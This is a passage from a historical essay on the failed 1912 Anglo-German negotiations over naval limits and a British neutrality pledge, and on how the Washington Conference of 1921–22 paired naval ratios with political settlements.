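The surviving versions of the German draft differ on which wars the neutrality pledge covered. In the one Haldane later printed, each country promised at least "benevolent neutrality" if the other became entangled in a war, no matter who had started it. Benevolent neutrality means staying out of the fighting while favouring one side where possible. In the version Asquith printed, the promise covered only a war in which the other country "cannot be said to be the aggressor". If obvious provocation by a third country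 forced either of them into a war, they would merely exchange views.

Asquith says that Bethmann sketched this version in his earliest conversations with Haldane. It may be slightly later, because its wording on unprovoked attack is almost the same as what Haldane said he had suggested on 10 February. A semi-official German newspaper, the *Norddeutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, published its own summary in July 1915, which New Zealand's Colonist carried by cable in *Britain and Germany* (1915). In that summary, Germany added the condition about the aggressor only after Britain had made a counter-proposal. The exact timing is uncertain, but Germany evidently first asked for neutrality in any war and then narrowed its request.

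In mid-March Grey offered his own text. Britain would "neither make nor join in any unprovoked attack upon Germany". It would also declare that no treaty, understanding or combination to which it belonged was aimed at aggression against Germany, and that it would not join one that was. Germany would give the same undertaking in return. The German ambassador, Count Metternich, asked Grey to add that Britain would naturally observe benevolent neutrality if war were "forced upon Germany". The Dominion's *Diplomacy of 1912* (1915) prints this clause in slightly different words, but with the same condition.

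The table compares what Britain would have had to do if Germany and France had gone to war and each had blamed the other. It includes the 1909 proposal because the later drafts grew out of the same demand.

| Text | Britain's promise | If Germany fought France and each blamed the other |
|---|---|---|
| Bethmann's proposal, 1909 | To stand aside if a third power attacked Germany | Stay out if France had attacked first |
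| German draft printed by Haldane, February 1912 | Benevolent neutrality in any war involving Germany | Stay out, whoever was to blame |
| Haldane's alternative, February 1912 | No unprovoked attack on Germany, and no part in plans for aggression against it | Free to help France, unless France had attacked without provocation |
| German draft printed by Asquith, early 1912 | The same as Haldane's alternative, plus benevolent neutrality if Germany could not be called the aggressor | Decide whether Germany was the aggressor, and stay out if it was not |
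| Grey's text, March 1912 | No unprovoked attack, and no present or future agreement aimed at one | Free to help France, unless France had attacked without provocation |
| Metternich's addition, March 1912 | Grey's text, plus benevolent neutrality if war was forced on Germany | Decide whether war had been forced on Germany, and stay out if it had |

Grey's text would have required Britain to give up little. He told Metternich that the French knew perfectly well they would get no British support for an aggressive war, and he was willing to put that in writing. Germany would therefore have gained little from it. The *Norddeutsche Allgemeine Zeitung* complained that civilised states already gave each other such assurances as a matter of course.

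The conditional German drafts are harder to judge. *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane mission, argues that they would have left Britain free to help any country that Germany attacked or provoked. It criticises historians from Sidney Fay in 1928 to Paul Kennedy in 1980 for writing as if Bethmann had never retreated from his demand for absolute neutrality. The drafts support the thesis on this point. Asquith makes the same mistake, or at least exaggerates, when he writes that the Kaiser and his advisers required "an absolute pledge of British neutrality" just after printing a German draft that contains a condition. He may have been describing how he thought Germany would treat the promise in practice.

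No outside body would have decided who the aggressor was, so Britain would have judged this for itself. The phrase "cannot be said to be the aggressor" even gave Britain the benefit of the doubt, since in most wars somebody can make a case against each side. On paper, a British government that wanted to help France could probably have found a way.

But it would have had to find one quickly in the middle of a crisis. The war of 1870 shows the difficulty. France declared war on Prussia after Bismarck published a shortened telegram that he expected to provoke the French. Under Bethmann's 1909 wording, Britain would have had to stay out of such a war, because France attacked first. Under the 1912 wordings, Britain could have argued either way. Ministers who wanted to stay out could have pointed to the treaty, and Germany would have accused Britain of breaking its word if it went in. France would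 have had to plan its defence without knowing what Britain would decide.

The exceptions in the German draft made matters worse. Neutrality would not apply where it conflicted with either country's existing agreements, and neither country could make new agreements that prevented it from staying neutral. These terms were the same for both countries, but Germany had a formal alliance with Austria, while Britain had only an understanding with France. A British Foreign Office statement of 1915, which Asquith quotes, argued that Germany could therefore have supported its friends in a European war, while Britain could not have helped its own at all. The draft would also have prevented Britain from later turning its understanding with France into an alliance.

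The Foreign Office overstated its case if it meant the version with the aggressor condition, because Britain could still have helped France against an aggressive Germany. Belgium was in a stronger position than France, since the exception for existing agreements would probably have covered a British decision to defend it under the treaty of 1839. Haldane still thought the draft might cause difficulties over Belgium.

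Grey refused Metternich's clause because he feared it would damage Britain's existing friendships. According to Cook, he also explained that if Britain bound itself to stand aside while Germany crushed France, it might later have to fight Germany alone. The clause did not plainly oblige Britain to stand aside in that case. But the French would have seen the word "neutrality" in a published agreement and could not have been sure how Britain would apply it.

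### The breakdown

For a few days in March a deal still looked possible. On 12 March Metternich indicated that Germany might withdraw the navy bill if the two governments found a suitable political formula. This went well beyond the slowdown Tirpitz had offered Haldane. The Cabinet discussed the British text on 14 March. Haldane and Harcourt pressed Grey to include the word "neutrality", but he resisted, and the text he gave Metternich did not contain it.

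Metternich found the text insufficient, and he and Grey argued about the extra clause over several meetings. They never established which German concession went with which British promise. Metternich had raised the possibility of withdrawing the whole bill, but the German government never definitely offered to, and the talks soon convinced Grey that Berlin would not change the bill significantly.

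Meanwhile, the Kaiser was making Bethmann's job harder. He insisted that Britain return to what he regarded as Haldane's original offer, although Haldane had gone to Berlin without authority to make one. When the Kaiser learned that Britain planned to move part of its Mediterranean fleet to the North Sea, he telegraphed that he would treat the move as a cause for war and mobilise. Bethmann offered to resign, and the Kaiser backed down. Asquith thought Bethmann had made a fatal blunder by not insisting on resigning.

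When Churchill introduced the British naval estimates in the House of Commons on 18 March, he said that Britain would build whatever it needed to keep its lead, but would match any German reduction. If Germany built no ships one year, Britain would build none either. Neither country would have to sign anything or accept a limit on its sovereignty. The proposal also removed neutrality from the bargain, since Germany could save money without any British promise about war. But it would have left Britain just as far ahead as before, and Germany did not take it up.

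Churchill made his remark about a German "luxury fleet" more than a month before this speech, though some accounts place it in the speech or soon after. Asquith places it in a speech at Glasgow in February. A cable from Berlin dated 12 February, which another New Zealand newspaper printed as *Britain and Germany*, describes German papers already discussing a speech that Churchill had made while Haldane was in the city. This fits the usual date of 9 February, the day Haldane met the Kaiser and Tirpitz.

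Churchill had said that the British navy was a necessity, whereas the German navy was "more in the nature of a luxury". Grey had made much the same argument in 1909, but Churchill's remark caused an uproar in Germany. One Berlin paper thanked Churchill for his candour at a time when his colleague was visiting "with his claws in velvet gloves". The Kaiser thought he was owed an apology. According to Asquith, supporters of a larger fleet seized on the word "luxury", the only phrase of Churchill's that circulated widely in Germany. His offer to match German reductions got far less attention.

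The German government put the Novelle before the Reichstag in late March without the changes Britain had wanted, and it passed by overwhelming majorities. This ended any real chance of exchanging naval limits for a political promise. Asquith wrote to Grey that he doubted whether it was wise to go on discussing formulas. He thought that nothing short of neutrality would satisfy Germany, and that was "a promise we cannot give". He added that Germany was not making any "firm or solid offer, even in exchange for that". The two governments kept talking for about two more months, mainly because neither wanted the blame for ending the discussions.

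## Why ships were not exchanged for neutrality

Historians still disagree about whether the talks failed mainly because Germany demanded a neutrality pledge or because it refused to change its navy bill. Asquith blamed both. Some historians put the main blame on Britain, which was winning the naval race and had little need to compromise. Negotiating naval limits separately from the pledge would have helped if the pledge prevented an agreement that was otherwise within reach, but not if the Kaiser and Tirpitz were never going to limit the fleet.

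### The threat to the entente

Sidney Fay's *The Origins of the World War* (1928) argued that the talks failed because Britain would not accept a political agreement that limited its freedom to help France, and because Germany was reluctant to make naval concessions. E. L. Woodward, in *Great Britain and the German Navy* (1935), thought that Haldane and Bethmann both wanted a settlement, but that German policy was chiefly an attempt to break up the Anglo-French entente, using naval concessions as an inducement. Röhl thinks the talks exposed the basic conflict between Britain's aim of preserving the balance of power in Europe and Germany's aim of leading the continent.

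German documents support this reading. In January, Bethmann told the Kaiser that an agreement would split the entente, and held out the prospect of German pre-eminence in Europe. On 7 February, the day before Haldane's first meeting, the Kaiser's naval adviser Admiral Müller noted that the Kaiser already saw himself as "leader of the United States of Europe". After the war, Bethmann wrote that the naval question had been important but not decisive. In a passage that Asquith quotes, he said an understanding with Germany meant that France and Russia "must lose the certainty" of British support for an anti-German policy.

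Asquith answered that France and Russia had never been certain of British help. He was right about the formal position, but France was relying on a good chance of that help, and a pledge of neutrality would have reduced it. In late March 1912 the talks so worried Sir Francis Bertie, the British ambassador in Paris, that he urged the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, to protest, without Grey's knowledge. Poincaré did so. The French had good reason to exaggerate the damage a pledge would do, but Grey could not be sure that they were bluffing.

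Asquith also argued that Britain would have had to refuse the pledge even without the entente, because it could not let Germany take the Channel ports. This argument fits the unconditional German draft better than the later ones, but it gives a reason for refusal that had nothing to do with French feelings. In *The Long Shadow of War*, Otte (2015) similarly argues that the pledge would have left Germany free to start a preventive war.

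These reasons explain why Britain refused the pledge, but not why Germany also turned down Grey's milder text, which would have done the entente very little harm.

### Tirpitz's veto

Klaus Hildebrand argued in 2008 that the decisive contest took place inside the German government. Bethmann and his foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, wanted better relations with Britain but lost to the Kaiser and Tirpitz, who wrongly believed that Germany could win the naval race. Wolfgang Mommsen, in a 1993 history of German foreign policy, criticized the civilians more. He thought the Kaiser had failed in his constitutional duties, but also that Bethmann and Kiderlen should have seen that Britain would never promise unconditional neutrality. He believed that only small steps and confidence-building measures could have led to an agreement.

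Mommsen also blamed Haldane for letting Tirpitz explain at length, unchallenged, why Germany needed the new ships. Mommsen argued that this led the Kaiser and Tirpitz to think their small concession was enough. Haldane sounds less passive in his own account, in which he told the two men that the world would laugh at such an agreement. But the Kaiser later demanded that Britain return to Haldane's supposed offer, so he had clearly misunderstood something.

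Bönker's article in 1914-1918-online concludes that the talks "never stood a chance". Neither country would accept terms that left it worse off, and Tirpitz could block any agreement a chancellor reached.

The Kaiser's behaviour fits this view. Metternich, the ambassador in London, warned Berlin that further naval expansion would lead to war. According to Asquith, the report displeased the Kaiser, and Metternich soon left his post, officially because of his health. Maurer (2014) quotes a letter of February 1914 in which the Kaiser told Bethmann that he wanted the subject of arms limitation "rolled up and put away for good". He complained that Britain was challenging his right to decide how much sea power Germany needed, and better terms were unlikely to overcome that objection.

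The evidence does not rule out that Germany would have given up the naval bill for a large enough concession. In February 1912 the Kaiser agreed to delay some of the new ships, and in March Metternich hinted that Germany might withdraw the whole bill. When Bethmann threatened to resign that spring, the Kaiser backed down. Britain never offered a pledge of neutrality, so we don't know what the Kaiser would have given for it. The documents support only the narrower claim that he and Tirpitz would not give up the bill for anything Britain was prepared to offer.

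### Britain's lead

Niall Ferguson's *The Pity of War* (1998) puts more of the responsibility on London. Bethmann wanted something in return for recognising British naval superiority, and Ferguson argues that Britain refused because it was strong enough at sea not to need a deal.

The figures partly support this. By the outbreak of war, according to 1914-1918-online, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. The British government had also shown in 1909 that it would raise taxes to pay for ships, even if that led to a constitutional crisis. The German government found it much harder to raise new revenue.

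Britain still had something to gain from a limit. The Novelle was about to push British naval spending up again, and many Liberals thought the race an appalling waste. Lloyd George called it "organised insanity". The government was willing to make concessions in return for a limit, but it would not promise neutrality.

A weaker Britain might still have refused to give the pledge. If it had been losing the naval race, it would have had more reason to want a limit on German building, but also more reason to keep the friendship of France, which had a navy of its own.

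Ferguson also writes, in a passage reprinted in The Concord Review's *World War One* (2024), that Germany lost the pre-war arms race "or believed that it was losing it", and that this belief persuaded its leaders to gamble on war before they fell too far behind. Fearon's model of a declining state predicts the same behaviour. But German leaders worried most about armies, especially Russia's. Bönker finds that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though its outcome added to the panic in Berlin about losing Germany's place as a world power.

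### A delay in return for a promise

The two concessions also differed in how easily each government could take them back. Historians of the mission rarely treat this difference as a separate cause, but it follows from the commitment problem that Fearon described. It also helps explain Asquith's complaint that Germany was making no firm offer.

If the two governments had signed in April 1912 and quarrelled a year later, Germany could have ordered its delayed battleship at once. Britain could have cancelled its neutrality pledge, but by then the French general staff might have stopped counting on British troops.

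Withdrawing the whole bill, as Metternich suggested, would have been a bigger concession than delaying it. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag in the January 1912 election, so Tirpitz had some reason to fear that he could never pass the bill later if he withdrew it. But the Novelle passed by large majorities, which suggests that this risk was small.

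France also had fewer options than Grey feared, because no other great power could give it comparable help at sea. Within months of Haldane's visit, France was arranging closer naval cooperation with Britain. But Britain had already refused the neutrality pledge by then, so this is weak evidence of how France would have reacted to one.

### If the talks had covered only ships

If Germany had dropped the neutrality pledge and the two governments had discussed only ships, Britain would gladly have signed a naval limit. In the scores used earlier to illustrate linkage, however, Germany lost a point from a limit on its own, and without the pledge it would have had nothing to make up for the loss.

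Maurer finds that Berlin wanted a political understanding before it would accept any naval limit, and the record supports this fairly well. When Bethmann offered to slow down building in 1909, he wanted a political agreement in return, and he said the same to Haldane in 1912. In his memoirs, which Asquith quotes, he wrote that he could not have abandoned the naval bill "without a perceptible alteration of the general political situation". Germany also turned down Churchill's repeated public proposals of a mutual pause in building, which had no political conditions. That refusal is imperfect evidence, because a pause would have preserved Britain's lead and public proposals from a British minister were awkward for Berlin to accept.

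Some Germans had their own reasons to want a limit. Adolf Wermuth, the treasury secretary, resigned in 1912 rather than accept the naval increases. Bethmann and the Foreign Office regarded battleships as bargaining chips. In 1913 Tirpitz complained that heavy taxes and the general wish for an understanding with Britain were making the Reichstag more receptive to a pause.

A naval limit without a pledge would have suited these people, but in 1912 they could not overrule Tirpitz and the Kaiser. A pledge might have helped them, because Bethmann could have presented it to the Kaiser as a diplomatic triumph won in return for the ships. The prospect of export markets had a similar effect in the trade talks that Davis studied. The demand for neutrality made agreement impossible for the British government, even though it was the best argument for agreement in Berlin.

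Britain had tried offering concessions other than neutrality. Its January memorandum offered help with colonies, and Grey's text promised not to join an attack on Germany. Combined with a naval limit, these offers were close to the milder package in the earlier example, which left both sides better off. The real German government evidently valued the milder promise much less than that example assumed.

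The thesis *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War* used the talks to test the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's claim that disarmament has no chance without a prior political settlement. It accepts the claim but adds that the two countries could not reach a political settlement until each regarded the other's naval policy as legitimate. Britain held to its two-power standard and Tirpitz insisted on a fleet that could deter Britain, so neither could accept the other's aim. If this is right, the order in which they discussed ships and politics hardly mattered, because both were part of the same dispute.

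But the British aim was less fixed than the thesis suggests. In March 1912 Churchill announced a different standard, 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany had under its existing law.

A treaty about ships alone was therefore very unlikely in 1912. The documents do not rule out a smaller agreement of the kind Mommsen had in mind. An obvious candidate was the exchange of shipbuilding information, which had come close to agreement in January.

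### The ratio of 1913

In February 1913 Tirpitz told the budget committee of the Reichstag that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, which matched Churchill's 60 percent margin. He did not ask for a neutrality pledge in return. The new ratio gave Germany 62.5 percent of British strength, on paper only slightly less than the two-thirds that the law of 1900 had aimed at, but he and Haldane had not been able to agree on any ratio a year earlier.

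Money explains much of the change. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan, and Germany could no longer afford to expand both its army and its navy. Otte describes the German Army Bill of 1913 as in effect a unilateral declaration of naval arms limitation. Grey attributed the friendlier German tone to "the extra 50 million required for increasing the German Army". By 1913 Germany was giving up little or nothing by limiting its navy, because the government needed the money elsewhere, so it had less need than in 1912 for a British promise in return.

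Grey did not try to turn the ratio into a treaty. He thought formal talks might prolong the race by giving Tirpitz and his supporters a chance to fight the shift in spending towards the army. For the same reason, he stopped Churchill from going to Kiel to meet the Kaiser in June 1914.

*The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914* (Maurer, 1992) gives more credit to British policy. Maurer compares the competition after 1912 to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to build regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Churchill's policy of matching German increases and reductions was a version of tit-for-tat. According to Maurer, leaders in both countries concluded that they benefited from mutual restraint. His explanation is compatible with Otte's, since a government short of money has more reason to respond to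 an offer to match its reductions.

The restraint was real but fragile. In the spring of 1914 Tirpitz asked for another 150 to 200 million marks to make the fleet readier for war. The Kaiser also wanted more ships, even though Tirpitz had concluded by then that building them would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead. Bethmann fended off Tirpitz's requests, but without a treaty he would have had to win the same argument again whenever the navy asked for more.

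### Agreements on other disputes

Britain and Germany also cooperated on matters other than ships. In October 1912 Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro went to war with Turkey and soon took most of its territory in Europe. Serbia wanted a port on the Adriatic and had Russia's support, but Austria was determined to keep Serbia from the sea. From December Grey chaired meetings of the great powers' ambassadors in London. Britain urged restraint on Russia and Germany did the same with Austria. The powers agreed to create an independent Albania, which denied Serbia its port, and avoided a general war.

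The conference worked partly because Britain and Germany kept their existing partners. As Otte explains, Grey could influence Russia only by staying in close touch with it and with France, and Germany was unlikely to restrain Austria unless someone was restraining Russia. Neither Britain nor Germany had to promise anything about a future war between Germany and France.

By August 1913 Britain and Germany had also drafted an agreement on the Portuguese colonies in Africa. It revised a secret 1898 treaty that set out which territories each would take if Portugal, short of money, had to give them up. The draft gave Germany a larger claim in Angola. Grey would sign only if the two governments published the text together with the older treaties, which included a British promise to defend Portugal's possessions. Germany objected to publication, and the draft was still unsigned when war broke out.

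The agreement on the Baghdad Railway got further. On 15 June 1914 Grey and the new German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, initialled a text under which Britain would stop opposing the line. Germany accepted that the railway would end at Basra unless Britain agreed to an extension to the Persian Gulf, and two British directors would join the company's board. France and Russia had already made their own railway agreements with Germany, so they had little reason to complain.

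Britain had made it easier to progress on these questions by dropping a condition of its own. In February 1912 Asquith and Lloyd George had wanted to discuss colonies only if Germany reversed its naval increase. Germany passed the Novelle, but Britain discussed colonies anyway. If the Cabinet had kept the condition, it would probably have lost the colonial talks without getting any reduction in German shipbuilding.

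But the railway was easier to separate from the alliances than the navy was, because Britain and Germany could both gain from the line, and a route to Basra had little effect on who would win a war in Europe. The two governments also understood the separation differently. Bethmann hoped that the colonial talks would eventually lead to a political agreement with Britain, so in effect he was still pursuing the neutrality pledge, but more slowly.

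### The naval letters to France

While relations with Germany improved, Britain's naval cooperation with France grew closer. The Novelle had increased the danger in the North Sea, so Britain brought battleships home from the Mediterranean. France concentrated its fleet in the Mediterranean, which left its northern coast exposed. The French wanted a written assurance, and on 22 and 23 November 1912 Grey and Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, exchanged letters.

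The letters said that talks between military and naval experts did not commit either government to fight. But the two governments would consult about joint action if one of them seriously feared that another country was about to attack without provocation, or that peace in Europe was otherwise at risk. Asquith said the Cabinet examined this text word by word. It required Britain to consult France but left Britain free to stay neutral. Germany had asked for much more, a promise of neutrality.

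Otte sees the letters as a way to manage the entente without taking on an obligation. *The Millstone*, a history of British policy towards France before the war, stresses the French pressure that produced them. It argues that the stronger partner in an entente is at the mercy of the weaker, because the French could answer any British attempt to limit cooperation by saying that the entente counted for nothing. Events in 1914 gave some support to each view. The British Cabinet was deeply divided at the beginning of August, so the letters had not settled whether Britain would support France. But on 2 August, before Germany invaded Belgium, the Cabinet promised to protect the French coast if the German fleet attacked through the Channel or the North Sea.

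By keeping its navy bill, Germany had therefore helped bring about the cooperation it had hoped to prevent. The bill's ships and crews gave Britain and France a practical reason to divide the seas between them.

### Détente and the bid of July 1914

Sean Lynn-Jones argues in *Détente and Deterrence* (1986) that improved Anglo-German relations made the crisis of 1914 more dangerous. The agreements of 1912–14 settled secondary disputes but did not resolve the main conflict over Germany's position in Europe. They also encouraged each government to expect too much of the other. German leaders came to think that Britain might stay out of a continental war. Grey expected Germany to restrain Austria, as it had during the Balkan wars, and was slow to threaten Berlin because he did not want to damage the new relationship.

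There is good evidence for the British half of this argument. *Détente 1914* (Otte 2013) reconstructs a plan to send Grey's private secretary, Sir William Tyrrell, on a secret mission to Germany in July 1914. After the Sarajevo assassination, Grey spoke to the German and Russian ambassadors on 6 and 8 July and relied on cooperation with Berlin to settle the crisis. Otte thinks this was reasonable, since cooperation had worked before and an early threat might have pushed Germany towards a preventive war. Grey's policy was sensible on the evidence he had, but it depended on Germany, which no longer wanted the same outcome.

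The German half is more doubtful, because Berlin had received a clear warning. On 3 December 1912 Haldane told Lichnowsky that Britain could not stand aside and let Germany crush France. The Kaiser was furious and called a meeting of his military chiefs five days later. According to 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, Lichnowsky later testified that German leaders were ready to risk British entry into the war. If so, a better understanding of British intentions might not have stopped them.

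Ferguson takes a view closer to Lynn-Jones's. In a passage quoted by a reviewer in VQR, he writes that uncertainty about Britain "probably made a continental war more rather than less likely", because it encouraged Germany to consider striking first. The reviewer replies that this seems to indict Germany more than Britain. It is also hard to see how Grey could have removed the uncertainty, because the Cabinet itself did not know what it would do until the last days of the crisis.

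On the evening of 29 July Bethmann tried once more to obtain British neutrality. He told the British ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen, that if Britain stayed out of the war, Germany would take no territory from France in Europe. When Goschen asked about the French colonies, Bethmann would not give the same assurance. He said Germany would respect Dutch neutrality if its enemies did. He could promise only that Belgium would keep its territory after the war if it did not side against Germany.

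Bethmann said nothing about ships. In 1912 he had at least offered slower building in exchange for neutrality, and the later drafts had excused Britain from the pledge if Germany was the aggressor. He now wanted neutrality in a war that was about to begin, and in return he offered to limit what Germany would take if it won. Britain would have had to stay neutral first and then trust a victorious Germany to keep its promise.

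The outbreak of war also showed how hard the aggressor condition would have been to apply. When Germany declared war on France on 3 August, it falsely claimed that French aircraft had bombed targets near Nuremberg. A British government bound by the 1912 draft would have had to judge that claim within hours, with several ministers looking for a reason to stay out. The invasion of Belgium the next day would probably have settled the question.

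Grey rejected Bethmann's proposal on 30 July. He said it would be a disgrace for Britain to make such a bargain at France's expense, and he refused to bargain away Britain's obligations to Belgium. But he added that if Europe got through the crisis peacefully, he would work for an arrangement to assure Germany that France, Russia and Britain would not pursue an aggressive policy against it or its allies. This assurance was close to the text he had offered Metternich in March 1912.

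## Political settlements that made naval limits possible: Washington, 1921–1922

In November 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Washington with several other powers. Within three months they agreed to stop competing in battleships and settled a number of political disputes. The Washington Conference is the strongest historical case for enabling linkage between rivals, because each of the three governments accepted a limit on its fleet partly in return for political terms that the others could grant without giving up too much.

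### A second naval race

The war had removed the German fleet, but another naval race was beginning. In 1916 Congress had authorised a navy equal to any in the world, and by 1921 American yards were building fifteen capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan planned a modern fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had started no capital ships since 1916, but in March 1921 the Cabinet set aside money for four very large ones. Lloyd George, by then Prime Minister, feared that a race with the United States would cause "precisely the same tension" as the one with Germany (quoted in John Maurer's essay in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994).

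Two earlier attempts to limit navies had failed. At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, Lloyd George threatened to withhold British support for the League of Nations, President Wilson's main project, unless Wilson accepted a naval limit that kept Britain ahead. Wilson did not give in to this blocking linkage. Later that year Grey, the former Foreign Secretary, went to Washington as ambassador and could not get an agreement either.

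### The ratios

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference by proposing that the naval powers immediately stop building capital ships and scrap many of their older ones. The American, British and Japanese fleets would then stay in the ratio 10:10:6.

Hughes based his proposal on the existing strength of each navy, not on how large a navy each country needed. He counted unfinished ships according to how much of the work was done. In a State Department telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he explained that this method gave Japan a ratio nearer 5 than 6, so he thought the offer generous. He wrote that if governments argued from their national needs instead, they would return to competitive building.

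Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, made a similar point in his official report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond 1922). A ratio based on need would have favoured Britain, with its scattered empire, and one based on wealth would have favoured the United States. The delegates based the ratio on existing strength instead, which avoided the kind of dispute that Haldane and Tirpitz had failed to settle.

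The Five-Power Treaty of 6 February 1922 also covered France and Italy. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists every ship each country could keep and sets ceilings for the replacement fleets.

| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
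| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States gave up 30 ships, including the 15 under construction, on which it had already spent $332 million. Britain gave up 20 and Japan 18.

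The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and it did not limit destroyers or submarines. The navies then began to compete in cruisers, though these cost much less than battleships. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, a critical article of April 1922 reprinted by Teaching American History, pointed out that over half the tonnage to be scrapped consisted of ships that were almost all too old or weak to fight in a modern fleet. That is a fair objection to the headline figures, but the cancelled ships would have been among the most powerful in the world.

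### Replacing the Anglo-Japanese alliance

Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and the American government disliked the alliance more as its relations with Japan worsened. Under the proposed ratio, the American fleet would equal Britain's and be two-thirds larger than Japan's. But if Britain and Japan fought together, the United States would face odds of 16 to 10.

Britain's alliance with Japan was unlikely to draw it into a war with the United States. When an MP asked in March 1921 whether Britain might have to help Japan in such a war, a minister cited a clause that released either ally from fighting a country with which it had a general arbitration treaty (Hansard, 1921). The exemption did not reassure the Americans. Hughes let the British know that he viewed renewal of the alliance in any form "with disquietude", and Maurer counts the end of the alliance among the American government's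 most important demands.

British ministers were reluctant to end the alliance with Japan. Arthur Balfour, who later led the British delegation, warned that Britain might "turn a faithful friend into a very formidable enemy" when it was not ready to fight one. According to a British statement of 1921 held by the National Library of New Zealand, the government's lawyers had concluded that the alliance would remain in force until one partner gave a year's notice. Britain therefore needed a way to end it without openly rejecting Japan.

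The delegates replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance with the Four-Power Treaty, which Britain, Japan, the United States and France signed on 13 December 1921. The four countries promised to respect one another's rights over islands in the Pacific, to hold a joint conference if they quarrelled about those rights, and to consult if an outside power threatened them. As Salmond explained, no signatory had to fight for another. The United States therefore no longer had to plan for a British obligation to Japan, while Japan still had a formal agreement with Britain.

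In his *Address to the Senate Laying Before it a Group of Treaties* (Harding 1922), President Warren Harding said that his administration had been unwilling to reduce armaments until it had "new guaranties of peace". He had an interest in saying so, because senators opposed the Four-Power Treaty more than any of the others. But the order of events supports his account, since the four governments signed that treaty almost eight weeks before the naval treaty.

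### China and the Pacific bases

The Nine-Power Treaty dealt with China, where a weak central government had left foreign powers competing for territory and privileges. Its nine signatories, including China and Japan, agreed to preserve China's independence and territory and to give all countries an equal chance to trade there. In a separate treaty with China, Japan agreed to return the territory in Shantung that it had taken from Germany in 1914.

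The political settlements were mainly Japanese concessions. The United States wanted a large fleet partly because Japan was expanding in East Asia, and it would have less use for one if Japan stopped. Norman Davis, an American diplomat, later said that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific "in consideration of a pledge of political stability".

Japan received its main compensation in Article XIX of the naval treaty. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, or to improve existing ones. The freeze included the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan). It did not cover Hawaii, or Singapore, which lay just west of the treaty's boundary for British possessions.

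The Japanese navy had long insisted on 70 percent of American strength. According to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's collection, Japanese planners gathered from intelligence reports that the American navy thought it needed a fleet at least 1.5 times the size of Japan's to attack across the Pacific. A 70 percent ratio would keep the American fleet just below that threshold, at 1.43 times the size of Japan's, while a 60 percent ratio would put it above, at 1.67 times.

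Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, discussed the problem with Hughes and Balfour on 2 December 1921. Robert Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 meeting at which an American official read out the minutes of that discussion. Kato still believed that Japan was entitled to 70 percent, and he asked how he could justify accepting 60 percent to his own people. He said that the proposed four-power agreement and a freeze on bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii would both help him greatly. Hughes replied that he would consider a freeze only as part of a comprehensive agreement that included the Four-Power Treaty and the American naval proposal.

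The freeze made up for the lower ratio because a fleet loses strength with distance from its bases. *A Naval View* put Guam 3,300 miles from Hawaii, too far for the American fleet, which could operate only about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii without another base. Guam and the Philippines were both less than 1,400 miles from the main Japanese bases. The article estimated that Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within two weeks, and that the United States would need about three years to fight its way back. On this view, the argument about 60 or 70 percent was "a cloud of dust" that hid what Japan really wanted.

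The article credits Japan with a more careful plan than the records show. According to Asada, Kato decided on hearing Hughes's opening speech that Japan would have to accept the American proposal, because he thought good relations with the United States mattered more than the exact ratio. He might therefore have settled for less. But he also considered the bases more important than the ratio, and the freeze on them gave him something to show the officers who opposed the deal.

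The United States gave up little by promising not to build new fortifications in the western Pacific. Maurer notes that neither the American nor the British government wanted to pay for large bases there. In 1936 Admiral William Standley, the head of the American navy, remarked that his country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them. Japan, however, gained a good deal from the promise. Enabling linkage needs this kind of difference in priorities.

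### Why these terms were affordable

Britain could replace its alliance with Japan more easily than it could have promised Germany neutrality in 1912, because Japan took part in the Washington talks. Japan no longer had an ally with a duty to help it in a war, but it joined the new pact, obtained the freeze on bases and could decide for itself whether those gains justified signing. France had no seat in the 1912 talks and would have received nothing for the damage to its security.

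A neutrality pledge would have restricted what Britain could do in a future war, whereas ending the alliance removed an obligation and left Britain free to choose a side.

The political terms also made war in the Pacific less likely, or at least harder to fight, so the three countries had less need of the ships they were giving up. The pledge of 1912 might have increased Britain's need for ships by leaving it to face a stronger Germany alone.

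All three governments wanted to save money. Salmond said the naval treaty's main purpose was financial and put the cost of each of Britain's four planned ships at about £10 million. Britain also owed the United States a large war debt. *A Naval View* estimated that Japan had been spending almost half its national revenue on the navy. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, the Japanese prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told parliament that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and keep a small surplus. Germany did not feel comparable financial pressure until 1913.

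Finally, Japan's navy minister wanted the agreement, whereas Bethmann had no such ally in the German navy. Hara Takashi, Takahashi's predecessor, had chosen the minister to lead the delegation because he thought that no civilian could restrain the navy. The minister's chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, opposed the 60 percent ratio and sent his objections to Tokyo without telling him. But the minister had already used a private channel to win the approval of the government and of Admiral Togo, Japan's most revered naval hero.

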